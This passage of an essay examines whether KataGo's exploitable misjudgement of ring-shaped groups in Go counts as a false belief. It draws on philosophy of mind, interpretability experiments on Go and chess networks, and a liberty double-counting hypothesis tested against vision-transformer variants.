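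The adversary predicted KataGo's moves by running KataGo's own network. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people particle by particle without attributing beliefs to them. The Martians could foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but they would miss the fact that many other movements would have placed the same order. For Dennett, that fact is part of a real pattern in human behaviour.

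Pelrine's description of KataGo didn't depend on the details of its network, and it carried over to another program, Leela Zero, which he beat far more often than the adversary did. Pelrine could also adjust his plan during a game, so the description may not account for the whole difference. Still, Dennett's theory leads us to expect this kind of pattern, which holds across separately trained networks.

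Ascribing this belief to KataGo is much less useful for predicting its other mistakes. Someone who knows only that KataGo thinks this ring is safe can't work out whether it will misjudge a horseshoe or a ring with a different inside group. The intentional stance even suggests a wrong answer, because a rational player who sees that a broken ring is in danger should see the same danger after the gap closes, and Wu found that KataGo does not. Knowing about the ring also doesn't help anyone predict that KataGo will give away two stones under one version of the superko rule. To predict errors like these, researchers have to study the network and its training, or search by brute force as the adversary did.

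### One false belief, or a pattern that breaks down

KataGo did not malfunction when it lost the cyclic group. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, distinguish false beliefs caused by a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs, such as delusions, from those that arise when the system works normally, such as beliefs based on incomplete information. If KataGo's error is a false belief, it is of the second kind. But our description of KataGo as a rational player with beliefs about which groups are safe may have failed.

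Dennett discusses a creature that follows a basic rule of logic on some subjects and ignores it on others. We could describe it by listing a separate rule for each subject. As the list grows, predicting the creature's behavior from its beliefs becomes more cumbersome, and eventually we drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance.

KataGo's rule would be that a surrounded group without eyes or enough liberties is in danger, unless it forms a ring. Adding one exception is easy, but the networks that Tseng and colleagues retrained usually resisted the kinds of rings they had trained against and lost to new kinds, so the rule for each network would need its own list of exceptions. "It thinks rings are safe" therefore describes the 2022 network much better than it describes those later networks.

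Dennett also argues that a false belief needs a special history, typically one that starts from true beliefs, as when someone believes a falsehood because a clever and usually honest friend told them. It is hard to find true beliefs that would lead KataGo to conclude that its ring is safe. We could say that it miscounts the ring's liberties, but then we have to explain the miscount, and that explanation will probably be about convolutions and weights.

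Dennett allows the history to begin with an illusion, however. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Suppose we reward a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures and then show him these lines. Dennett points out that the man will press the button under the line that looks longer. The way his visual system works causes the mistake, and he has no reasons that would justify it, but his belief still predicts what he does. KataGo's judgement of the ring could be a false belief of this kind.

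Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that Dennett demands too much rationality of believers. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes the boy is bad at sums. He doesn't conclude that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or stop attributing beliefs to the boy. If believers had to be perfectly rational, we could never say that someone had miscalculated. By this looser standard, KataGo can have beliefs about groups even if it fails to apply them consistently to cyclic ones.

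But Stich admits that we are more tolerant of familiar mistakes than of mistakes we can't imagine making. KataGo's error is partly familiar, since people also miscount the liberties of long groups, but it is strange that KataGo keeps ignoring the ring while the opponent closes in.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a way to compare descriptions that have exceptions. He prints 900 dots in black and white bars and then corrupts some of them. A description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" can be shorter than a list of all 900, and Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows such a shorter description. He then imagines two people who can both get rich by betting on what comes next, Jones by using a simple pattern and accepting more errors, and Brown by using a more complicated one and making fewer.

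Suppose Jones bets that KataGo will defend every group that needs defending, and Brown bets the same way but adds that KataGo thinks endangered rings are safe. Brown's addition will hardly ever help him in ordinary games, because such rings rarely arise in them, but it would have helped every time in Pelrine's games on KGS. Since Brown's description is only a few words longer, it is better for anyone who expects KataGo to face an attacker.

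A third person might bet that KataGo thinks its opponent will not attack the ring. Success semantics had trouble excluding this belief because it leads to the same moves when KataGo owns the ring. Dennett holds that two interpretations can conflict and still predict about equally well, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct. If KataGo's play with the other colour didn't separate the two beliefs either, he could say that there was no further fact about which one KataGo held.

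Millhouse (2021) proposes a test that demands more of the system itself. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be enough to interpret the system that way. For KataGo, such a program might average the ownership predictions over a group's stones and output "KataGo thinks this is safe" when the average is above some threshold. If this output matched the groups that KataGo leaves alone, including rings, the belief would be more than a convenient summary of the play.

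A prediction that goes beyond the attack also follows from Brown's description. If KataGo thinks that closing a ring makes a group safe, it should sometimes close one to rescue a group in trouble, even when this doesn't help. Researchers could set up positions where one move closes the ring and another saves the group. If KataGo chose to close the ring, the supposed belief would be guiding its choices in new situations, as beliefs should. If it detected the danger beforehand but never closed a ring to try to escape it, the case for a breakdown would be stronger.

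Judging from the games, "KataGo thinks this ring is safe" is a good description of the 2022 network, because it predicts a long run of moves and people can use it without knowing anything about the weights. But it doesn't explain well why KataGo makes the error.

### Davidson's two conditions

Donald Davidson also tied belief to interpretation, but he set a condition that KataGo probably can't meet. His starting point, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, was that to interpret a stranger we must assume that most of what the stranger believes is true. We begin with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and leave room for mistakes about harder ones.

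In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson asks whether people in antiquity really believed that the earth was flat. If they believed almost nothing true about the earth, it is unclear that they were thinking about the earth at all. A false belief therefore needs many true ones to determine what it is about.

KataGo plausibly meets this condition. Its play fits the facts about which ordinary groups can survive, and it is usually right about a ring with a gap in it. This accuracy gives us a reason to say that its error about cyclic groups concerns their safety and not some unrelated property, and we would not have that reason if it misjudged most groups.

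Davidson also requires a believer to have the concept of belief. He argues in the same essay that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken, which requires a grasp of the difference between true and false belief. He thinks only creatures who interpret one another's speech have this grasp. "Rational Animals" (1982) adds an argument from surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and then find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I notice that my belief was false, and to notice this is to have a belief about a belief.

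KataGo's estimate can collapse within a few moves, which looks a little like surprise, and its search replaces old averages with new ones. But nothing we know of in the network represents the old figure as an opinion that turned out to be wrong. In training, a separate calculation compares each estimate with the result and adjusts the weights. By Davidson's standard, then, KataGo has no false belief about the ring, and no true beliefs about ordinary groups either.

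Davidson's standard also implies that dogs and babies have no beliefs, which many philosophers find hard to accept. A dog that digs for a bone and finds nothing may start digging a metre away. It has corrected a mistake about where the bone is, and it doesn't seem to need thoughts about its earlier opinion to do so. It seems, then, that a creature can be mistaken without understanding that it can be mistaken. A defender of Davidson can reply that the dog merely changed its behaviour, but then needs to explain why we can predict the change so well by assuming that the dog has beliefs.

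Dennett ascribes beliefs to a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and he still does so after someone has tricked the mouse into a stupid belief. He is more hesitant about a duckling that follows the first moving thing it sees. We say it "believes" the thing is its mother, but we put the word in quotation marks because the duckling's behaviour adapts so little.

KataGo resembles the mouse in ordinary play, where it adjusts to threats of every kind, but it is closer to the duckling when it deals with rings. The frozen network kept losing rings to the adversary and could not learn from the losses. Search makes it somewhat more adaptable, since the estimate falls when the capture is close enough for the search to find.

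### Four standards from language models

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a state inside a language model is enough like a belief to be called one. They look inside the model because its behaviour reveals little about any stable goals. KataGo's aim is much clearer, so its moves are better evidence, but the standards can still serve as a checklist. We can apply them to the claim "this group is alive" instead of to a sentence that a language model might treat as true.

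Their first standard is accuracy. The state should usually be right on questions where we expect the system to know the answer, though not on every subject. KataGo's outputs do well when tested on ordinary groups, and their errors on rings don't disqualify them. But a high score can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes, small programs that read a larger model's internal states, which seemed to detect whether the model took a sentence to be true. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when sentences containing "not" were added. A probe for "alive" trained only on ordinary groups might fail on rings for the same reason, even if KataGo had no false belief.

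Coherence requires the state to give the same answer to different forms of the same question, and to be consistent with logic and probability. KataGo should judge a position and its rotation the same way. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo by default averages its policy over the symmetries of the board, so some of this coherence comes from the surrounding program. The stones of a group live or die together, so KataGo's ownership predictions for them should also be close.

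The standard also requires attitudes to combinations of claims, which the ownership head doesn't provide. If KataGo can't predict which of two groups will win a race, the head can give the points of both groups values near zero. It would give the same values if the groups' fates were unrelated, so its output can't represent the claim that exactly one of them will die.

Uniformity means that the same kind of state carries the belief across different subjects, so one method can read it everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against this in language models, because the pattern that marks a statement about cities as true seems to change when the statement is negative. They expect how a model can meet this standard to change as methods for reading networks improve. KataGo would meet it if one state marked groups as safe in corners, in races and in rings. If a separate state marked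 safety in rings, it would be harder to say that KataGo applies its usual idea of safety to them and gets the answer wrong.

The last standard, use, requires the system to rely on the state as a believer relies on a belief. As under success semantics, the value estimate meets this standard when KataGo searches, and the ownership output fails it. To test a state in the earlier layers, Herrmann and Levinstein recommend changing it directly and observing the effect. With KataGo, a researcher could take a position where the ring is in danger, switch the state from "safe" to "in danger", and see whether the policy head now proposes the move that saves the ring.

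## What changes in the network when the ring is broken

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes a state inside KataGo's network to see whether it then defends the ring. Researchers have studied the pattern of KataGo's errors and compared the network's internal numbers on nearly identical boards.

### What a pattern of errors can reveal

In the 1970s a schoolboy had to add 2975 and 1828 to solve a word problem, and he answered 3191. Brown, Burton and colleagues found a consistent error in his arithmetic, which they described in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977). Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the units. From right to left, the columns came to 13, 9, 17 and 3, and he wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3. His teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word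 problems as well as with arithmetic, where his mistakes already seemed random.

He did the same in multiplication. For 68 × 46 he multiplied 8 by 6, got 48 and wrote down the 4. One faulty step that both skills share explains this better than two separate weaknesses. KataGo's policy and value heads both go wrong on rings, and both take their input from the same earlier layers, which suggests a shared fault in those layers too.

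To diagnose such errors, Brown and colleagues broke arithmetic into small procedures and wrote faulty versions of each. Running a faulty version shows the answers it would produce. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 14222 for 15300 − 9522 instead of 5778. Brown and VanLehn wrote in 1980 that the group had used such programs on thousands of students' work and had compiled an extensive catalogue of subtraction errors.

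Different procedures can give the same wrong answer. Brown and colleagues made a game in which teachers had to work out what procedure a simulated student was using. One team saw that the student had answered 13 to 17 + 5. They guessed that the student added the carried digit to the units digit, turning the 12 in the first column into a 3. On that theory 21 + 39 should come to 51, but the student answered 15, and then answered 21 to 51 + 1707. All three answers fit a student who adds up every digit in the problem, but the team could not have distinguished the two procedures from the first example alone.

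*Errors in Children's Subtraction* raises the same difficulty for real children. It models subtraction as a set of rules and produces errors by leaving out a rule or adding one that belongs to another kind of sum. Leaving aside misremembered number facts, the model accounted for about two-thirds of the errors in more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds. It also gave a simpler explanation of the errors that Brown and Burton analysed in 1978. A consistent error is therefore good evidence that some procedure produces it, but weaker evidence about which one. To tell the possible procedures apart, we need test cases on which they give different answers.

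### Breaking the ring and leaving the rest alone

Wu tested KataGo on broken rings and illustrates the comparison with three positions. KataGo misjudges only position A, in which a group closes into a ring around enemy stones. In B and C, the surrounding group does not link back to itself.

It may seem that breaking the ring must let the inside group out. It need not, if the break is a crosscut:

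```
X O
O X
```

The two black stones belong to the ring but touch only diagonally, so the ring no longer closes at this point. The two white stones, one inside the ring and one outside, also touch only diagonally, so the inside group is as enclosed as before.

One person doubted that the ring shape could fully explain the error, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. Wu replied that this supports his view, since the error appears only when there is a large ring. It appears whether most of the ring's liberties are outside it or in the space it shares with the inside group.

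He also tried test positions on the raw networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original attack even beats a program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that does not rely on convolutions. The problem is therefore not specific to one set of weights.

Wang and colleagues made the comparison stricter with four minimal pairs:

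| Pair | Difference between the two boards | The ring | The group's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | two neighbouring stones swap colours | closed on one board, cut on the other | dead on both |
| Human game | one stone changes colour | closed on one board, cut on the other | dead on both |
| Live ring | one stone moves by one point | closed on one board, one stone short on the other | alive on both |
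| Control | the latest move is in a different place | already broken on both | the same on both |

The two boards in the hand-made pair have the same score and the same best next moves, and every group has the same liberties and the same life-or-death status. In the pair from a human game, the score differs by at most one point, which does not change who is winning. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards in each pair very differently.

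With best play, the same player wins on both boards of a pair, so two very different estimates cannot both be right about best play. The ring is dead, so the estimate that favours its owner is wrong. This follows from the rules of Go and requires no theory about what KataGo's states mean. If the estimates are instead read as predictions about self-play, both could be right, provided that a copy of KataGo would capture the cut group but overlook the capture of the ring.

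### Where the boards diverge inside the network

Each layer of the network turns the board into a new set of numbers, called activations. The 40-block network has 256 channels in every layer, and each channel holds one number for each point on the board. Wang and colleagues recorded the activations without running a search, counting the input layer as layer 1 and the blocks as layers 2 to 41.

Wang and colleagues began by comparing nine versions of this network on the closed ring from the human game. One was the version the adversary had attacked, four were earlier and four were later, at roughly equal intervals of training. Only the last two had trained on ring positions. In each layer, they found the largest difference in activation between a version and the attacked one. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so they divided this difference by the attacked network's largest activation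 in that layer.

The versions hardly differed up to about layer 11. After that the newest one began to diverge from the others, more clearly from layer 16 and sharply from layers 21 and 22. With each channel first averaged over the board, both ring-trained versions separated from the rest after layer 21. The other later versions had also trained for longer than the attacked one, but without ring positions, and they stayed much closer to it. More ordinary training therefore does not explain the gap.

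Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the misjudgement happens in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. But retraining changes whichever weights most easily reduce the error, and these may not be the ones that cause it. A late layer could learn to correct a mistake made in an early one. The comparison also used only a ring position, so it doesn't show that the late layers changed less in their response to ordinary groups.

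When Wang and colleagues ran the attacked network on the two boards from the human game, the activations in layer 25 were fairly similar. In layer 26, a few channels differed strongly. The two that differed most, which the researchers call M4 and K15, differed across the whole board.

The same channels stood out when they compared the attacked network with the newest ring-trained version on the closed ring. Retraining had changed these channels in much the same way as cutting the ring did. The channels also stood out in the hand-made pair, but the difference had the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues found that the sign depends on whose turn it is.

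In the live-ring pair, the two channels still differed visibly, but more faintly. In the control pair, where the ring was already broken, they showed nothing unusual. Changing any stone will alter some activations, but the control suggests that these channels were responding to the closing of the ring rather than to small edits in general.

### What the two channels might stand for

M4 and K15 probably do more than detect closed rings, because a live ring affects them less than a dead one does. They also can't accurately track whether the group is safe, because its true status is the same on both boards of every pair.

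The results fit better if the channels reflect the network's own estimate of safety, including its mistakes. The network would rate the dead group safe when the ring is closed and dead when the ring is cut, so its estimate would change a lot. It would rate the live group safe either way. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the response is fainter for the live group because that group is safe regardless of the "illusion created by the cycle". On this interpretation, the channels would be very close to the false representation that several of the philosophical theories require.

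But the live-ring pair also differs from the two dead-ring pairs in how the ring is broken. On its second board, the ring is missing one stone and could still close, whereas in the other pairs an enemy stone cuts it. Based on games the adversary lost, Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo treats a ring with one stone missing as still complete. The channels may therefore have changed less because the network treated the two boards as more alike, rather than because the group was alive. Testing a live ring cut by an enemy stone would distinguish these explanations.

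The channels also change over the whole board, though we would expect a judgement about one group to show up mainly at that group's stones. The difference first fills the board in layer 26. Convolutions spread information too slowly to explain this, so the difference probably spread through the whole-board averages.

Channels like that could well carry an overall evaluation of the game, such as which player is ahead and by how much. It would change sign with the player to move. It would also change greatly when a dead ring is cut and the network stops counting it as safe, much less when a living ring is cut, and not at all in the control pair. Everything Wang and colleagues observed in M4 and K15 therefore fits equally well whether the channels represent the error's effect on the game or a judgement about the ring.

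To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could take a position without a ring and move the same number of points from one player to the other, for instance by killing an ordinary group in a far corner. If M4 and K15 changed in the same way, they would be tracking the score. If they changed only when the ring or the groups near it did, that would strengthen the case that they reflect a judgement about safety.

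None of this shows that the channels cause KataGo's mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that the versions of the network begin to differ several layers before layer 26, so these channels may only be where the problem has its strongest effect, not where it starts. Later layers might also make little use of them. Wang and colleagues propose intervening on the channels but did not try it.

### A channel that does affect the move

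In 2023, interpretability researchers intervened in another Go program, Leela Zero. They studied how its network evaluates ladders, which run diagonally across the board and usually end in capture unless one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is already in the way. Leela Zero's input has no features for ladders or liberties, so the network has to compute this from the stones.

The researchers made 50 pairs of boards, each with a ladder breaker on one board and none on the other. Without the breaker, the policy head typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7%, and with it 3.4%. They then ran the network on the boards without a breaker, but replaced some of its activations with those from the matching boards that had one. This technique is called activation patching. They measured its effect as

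(L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without)

where each L is the average logarithm of the probability of the ladder move. The result is 0 if the replacement does nothing, and 1 if it has the full effect of putting the breaker on the board.

Replacing a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks gave 79.9%, while the next most influential channel gave 15.7%. Replacing channel 118 lowered the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although it changed only 1,805 numbers and no stones.

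Leela Zero clearly relies on channel 118, but what the channel represents is less clear. When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the policy changed completely but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. So the channel cannot mean "this ladder fails". It seems closer to "a defender's stone lies along this diagonal", and other parts of the network must compute whether there is a ladder for the stone to break. Even when a channel has a strong causal effect, finding out what it represents requires testing positions where one possible meaning applies and another doesn't.

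Similar work on chess has found information that researchers can read from a network but that the network may not use. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) applied patching to the chess program Leela and found that changing the activations on squares where certain future moves would land had an unusually large effect on its output. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) added probes. These could read information about the opponent's upcoming moves even where patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used it.

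*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how to test whether a network uses the information that a probe decodes from its activations. A researcher edits the activations, without changing the network's input, until the probe decodes a board that differs from the real one on a chosen square. If the predicted moves change to fit the edited board, the network is using that information.

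### Two tests from 2026

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for the same kind of reliance by having an adversary try to force illegal moves from language models playing chess. They trained 24 models on lists of chess moves without ever showing them a board, so the models had to infer where the pieces were from the moves. The adversary played White and made only legal moves, and it could force illegal moves from every model.

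One version of the adversary chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This should lead to illegal moves if the models used the board that the probe reads. For all twelve models trained on random games, this adversary did worse than one that picked legal moves at random. Against a model trained in the usual way on ten million random games, it succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for random moves. An adversary that looked directly for moves likely to provoke an illegal reply succeeded 97.2% of the time.

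Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board that the probe reads does not causally affect the choice of the next move. The failed attack alone does not prove this, since an error about a pawn in the corner may not matter to the next move. Still, KataGo could have the same problem. A probe might read "safe" from the network whenever a ring is in danger, even if that reading has nothing to do with KataGo's failure to defend.

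The other study, *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026), used minimal pairs in Go. Chen and colleagues gave LoGos, a language model that recommends and explains Go moves, further training on Go terms and then tested it. A move puts a group in atari if it leaves that group with exactly one liberty. The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the placement of one stone, so that the same move gives atari on one board but not on the other.

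The model labelled both boards correctly in only 14.6% of pairs and predicted atari on both in 58.1%. Its accuracy also fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more. This could mean that the model responds to features that usually accompany few liberties without computing how many there are.

The model's labels also correlated with its preferences. On the boards where the move did not give atari, playing it was a serious mistake. When the model's estimates for these boards clearly favoured either this move or the better one, it preferred the mistake 90.8% of the time if it had labelled the move atari, and half the time if it had not. A false belief about atari may have led the model to the bad move, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label influenced the preference, and some other misreading of the board could have produced both.

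In the LoGos pairs, the fact in question changes and the model's answer usually stays the same, whereas in Wang and colleagues' KataGo pairs, the facts stay the same and the evaluation changes. A state that represents a group's safety should change when the group's safety changes and not otherwise. Testing this for rings would also require pairs in which the ring stays closed but gains or loses a liberty that decides whether it lives.

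Wu has already made similar positions. When he added rings to KataGo's training in December 2022, he spent hours writing contrasting examples in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or eyes, according to a message that Wang and colleagues quote.

### The experiment that would settle it

Recent work on game-playing networks has moved mostly to chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for example, breaks a network's activations into many features, proposes a meaning for each from the squares where it is most active, and tests that meaning against a rule written in terms of chess. Researchers could apply the same test to KataGo, because a short program can find every closed ring in a set of positions. They could then measure how often M4 and K15 respond to rings and how often they respond to something else.

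To test for a judgement of safety, researchers would first train a probe on the 2022 network using only ordinary groups. The probe should learn whether the opponent can capture the group, not how many liberties it has, because some liberties take the opponent more than one move to fill. Simple races would be useful for this because their outcomes can be worked out exactly. They would then apply the probe to endangered rings and to the same groups with the ring cut.

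Such a probe can fail on rings even if KataGo has no false belief, so the researchers would also need to intervene. The dead rings in the existing pairs won't work for this, because no move can save them. The researchers would do better to start with a position like the one before move 189 in Pelrine's annotated game, where KataGo could still have saved the ring, and pair it with a board on which the ring is cut and KataGo does find the saving move.

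If the suspected state is responsible for the error, copying it from the partner board into the network's run on the ring should make the policy head propose the saving move. Copying the state from the ring into the run on the partner board should make KataGo abandon a group that it would normally defend. As a check, the researchers would make equally large changes to other channels and confirm that the predicted ownership of distant groups stays the same.

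In the most informative step, the researchers would take a position with no ring, where an ordinary group is in danger, and insert the internal state that the network has when it processes a closed ring. If KataGo then left the group undefended, that state would represent safety for groups in general. If its play did not change, the state would probably be specific to rings.

| Probe's reading of an endangered ring | Effect of changing the state | Best explanation |
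|---|---|---|
| safe | changes KataGo's defence of rings and of ordinary groups | the network falsely represents the ring as safe |
| safe | changes its defence of rings only | the network detects the ring, perhaps correctly, and later layers wrongly treat it as a reason not to defend |
| in danger | strengthening it makes KataGo defend the ring | the network represents the danger, but something later overrides it |
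| no better than chance | no small set of changes has an effect | the network probably has no separate representation of the ring's safety |

The last result would be the hardest to interpret. Replacing every activation in a layer with those from the partner board is bound to reproduce KataGo's behaviour on that board, so the researchers would need to find how small a replacement is enough. In Leela Zero, one channel had most of the effect in the first five blocks, but after that the ladder judgement was spread across much of the network. If KataGo's judgement of a ring is similarly spread out by layer 26, changing M4 and K15 could fail even though the network represents the ring as safe. The researchers would have to search the earlier layers too, starting around layer 11, where the retrained network first differs.

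## Why ring-shaped groups are misjudged

When a ring closes around enemy stones, KataGo's evaluation can change drastically even though the group's real prospects stay the same. The network must be responding to some property that changes when the ring closes, but nobody has established which one, and what KataGo gets wrong depends on the answer. The network could be overcounting the ring's liberties, which would make its count false, or it could be registering only that the ring resembles groups that usually survive, which may be true.

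### Liberty counts passed from stone to stone

Wu gives the most detailed explanation, comparing a convolutional network to a game of telephone because each layer passes information only between nearby points. Wu thinks training would easily lead such a network to pass running totals of liberties along the stones of a group. If a stone gets a total of three from its east neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to its west neighbour.

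Written as a rule, the message m from stone i to a neighbouring stone j is

m(i→j) = ℓ(i) + the sum of m(k→i) over every neighbour k of i except j

Here ℓ(i) is the number of liberties touching stone i, and "neighbour" means an adjacent stone in the same group. The rule leaves out j's message to i so that j doesn't get its own liberties straight back. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus all the messages it receives.

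The longer black row in the race described earlier had four stones, each with one liberty below it. The rule gives every stone the right total:

| Stone | Own liberties | Message from the left | Message from the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | none | 4 |

Further steps change nothing, because the messages stop at the ends of the row. The rule also works on groups that branch, so long as no branch leads back to the rest. (An empty point in the crook of a bend touches two stones of the group, so the rule counts it twice, but a single three-by-three convolution covers both stones and could correct this.)

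Now take a closed ring of 12 stones with three liberties, one at every fourth stone, each touching only that stone. All messages start at zero, and each step updates them once. On a ring there is no end where a message can stop, so the totals keep growing:

| Steps | Total carried in each direction | Total a stone receives from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 |

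After 24 steps, the count has gone round the ring twice in each direction, so it includes each of the ring's three liberties four times. A stone therefore receives a count of 12 instead of 3.

Stopping sooner would help, but the right number of steps depends on the length of the ring. After five steps on this 12-stone ring, each stone's count includes the liberties of every other stone except the one directly opposite, and a sixth step counts that stone's liberties twice. A straight row of 12 stones needs 11 steps, and the same layers have to handle both shapes. The 40-block network has two convolutions in each block, enough for about 80 steps.

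This example illustrates the hypothesis, but nobody has extracted such a count from KataGo's network. The ring is also simplified. A real ring of 12 stones encloses at most four points, and enemy stones inside would need an empty point, which would touch at least two of the ring's stones.

To count a ring's liberties correctly, the messages would have to record which liberties they already include. Wu expects this to take more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. The miscount comes from adding liberties together. A message that indicated only whether the group has any liberties would still be correct on a ring, because going round again would not change it.

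Wu is over 70% confident that this account is qualitatively right, or at least that convolutions and a shortage of examples are together the main cause of the error.

### How little the error cost in training

Some rings cause no problem. The small ring of stones around a one-point eye is extremely common, a few layers are enough to cover all of it, and the network has to recognize it to judge eyes. A large ring that is safe for some other reason also causes none, because the network still correctly judges it safe when its count is inflated.

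Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings appear in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Training put little pressure on KataGo to learn about ring-shaped groups. If KataGo gave the eventual loser a 99% chance of winning throughout one game in every thousand, each of those estimates would have a penalty of 4.6, but together they would add less than 0.005 to the average penalty over all games. Raising the winner's estimated chance from 70% to 71% in ordinary positions would reduce the penalty there by about 0.014, three times as much.

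### Which count would be wrong

The errors fit the hypothesis well. If messages circulate around the ring, cutting the ring should remove the error, and the error should occur whichever side of the ring the liberties are on. Both predictions hold in Wu's test positions.

However, the input features that Wu lists already mark stones with one, two or three liberties, so KataGo does not need to count numbers that small. In the worked example, the input would correctly mark all 12 stones as having three liberties, and the network would have to override it to get the count wrong.

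KataGo makes mistakes even when its input gives the right number of liberties. It often stays confident until just before a ring is captured, even though a solidly connected ring has usually had three liberties or fewer for a few moves by then. Wang and colleagues describe a similar mistake in the adversary's earlier attacks, which targeted large groups that mostly were not rings. KataGo often filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and lost both, although the input again gave the right number.

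So a correct count of literal liberties does not guarantee a correct judgement. One reason is that strong players rely on a less exact count, which they might call fighting liberties. This is the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. Suppose a group has two liberties, an eye and a point where the attacker could be captured at once unless it first connects its stones. The attacker then needs three moves to capture the group, so the group has three fighting liberties. A group can also have different numbers of fighting liberties against different enemy groups, and a ko can make the number uncertain.

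No input feature supplies this number, so the network has to put it together from different parts of the group. It could double-count on a ring even if the literal count in the input is correct. This version of the hypothesis avoids the objection about the input, but it is harder to test because there is no exact definition to compare the network's number with.

The network might also count the same eye twice. If one part of the ring has an eye, or something close to one, messages about it could travel around the ring and be counted as a second eye. This would explain KataGo's extreme confidence better than extra liberties would. A group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, and such groups survive in almost every training game. A group with many liberties but no eyes can still lose a capturing race or die slowly among living enemy stones, so its safety depends on the rest of the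 position.

Rings with a gap are a further difficulty for the simple rule, under which a ring with a gap is just a bent row and the count should be right. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo treats a ring with one stone missing as complete, and their example is the position at move 189 of the game that Pelrine annotated. By their description, the best-known ring in this debate was one stone short of closed when KataGo failed to defend it.

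The hypothesis can cope with this if the messages also cross gaps that the opponent cannot exploit. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap:

```
X . X
X . X
```

If White plays on one of the empty points, Black plays on the other and connects. The two pairs work as one group in practice, so training a network to win should favor counting them together. An enemy stone that cuts the ring, however, stops the link from forming. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained gets its victim to form rings that include several bamboo joints. Allowing for such links makes the hypothesis's predictions depend on which gaps the network treats as connections, and nobody has measured that.

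The captured groups that were not rings are also a reason not to attribute too many errors to double counting. Early KataGo networks without search had trouble judging liberties in a variety of positions, according to the team's Go expert. Leela Zero, whose input has no liberty counts, sometimes fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left. These networks may rely on many rules of thumb that nearly always work, and the failure on rings may just be the easiest failure to exploit.

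### A network without convolutions

If the step-by-step spread of information causes the error, a network that can connect distant points directly might avoid it. The team behind the attack first tried convolutions that cover larger squares (larger kernels), so that information could travel round a ring in fewer steps, but the problem did not improve. However, they trained these networks on KataGo's old self-play games, and the networks may have learned the same mistakes from the results of those games.

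Tseng and colleagues then ran a cleaner test with a vision transformer, which divides the board into squares of two by two points. In each layer, every square can receive information from any other, however far away. They kept KataGo's input features and heads but trained the new network from scratch on its own games, so it could not have learned the error from KataGo's games.

They started with 4 layers, then moved to 8 and finally 16, training each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it played its own. Training took 563 days of computing on a single V100 processor, less than 3% of what they estimate the 2022 KataGo network took. They estimate that with 32,768 visits per move, the final network plays as well as the best humans. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer* explains that it lost the other after going wrong in a complicated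 corner opening that earlier programs had also played badly.

The transformer still misjudges rings. Without further training, the original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, about the same rate as against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. An adversary trained further against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one of those games, the transformer captured the inside group at move 255, which is how a human would normally defend. The adversary then placed new stones in the space and captured the ring at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits.

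The transformer still loses to the attack on 13-by-13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues constructed an 11-by-11 position that it misjudges at 512 visits. This is evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to take in a whole board, because the transformer should then do much better on small boards. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might not have the weakness.

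A 10-block convolutional network, trained in the same way for comparison, also lost heavily to the adversary that had trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited was not peculiar to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, but the convolutional one did so at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

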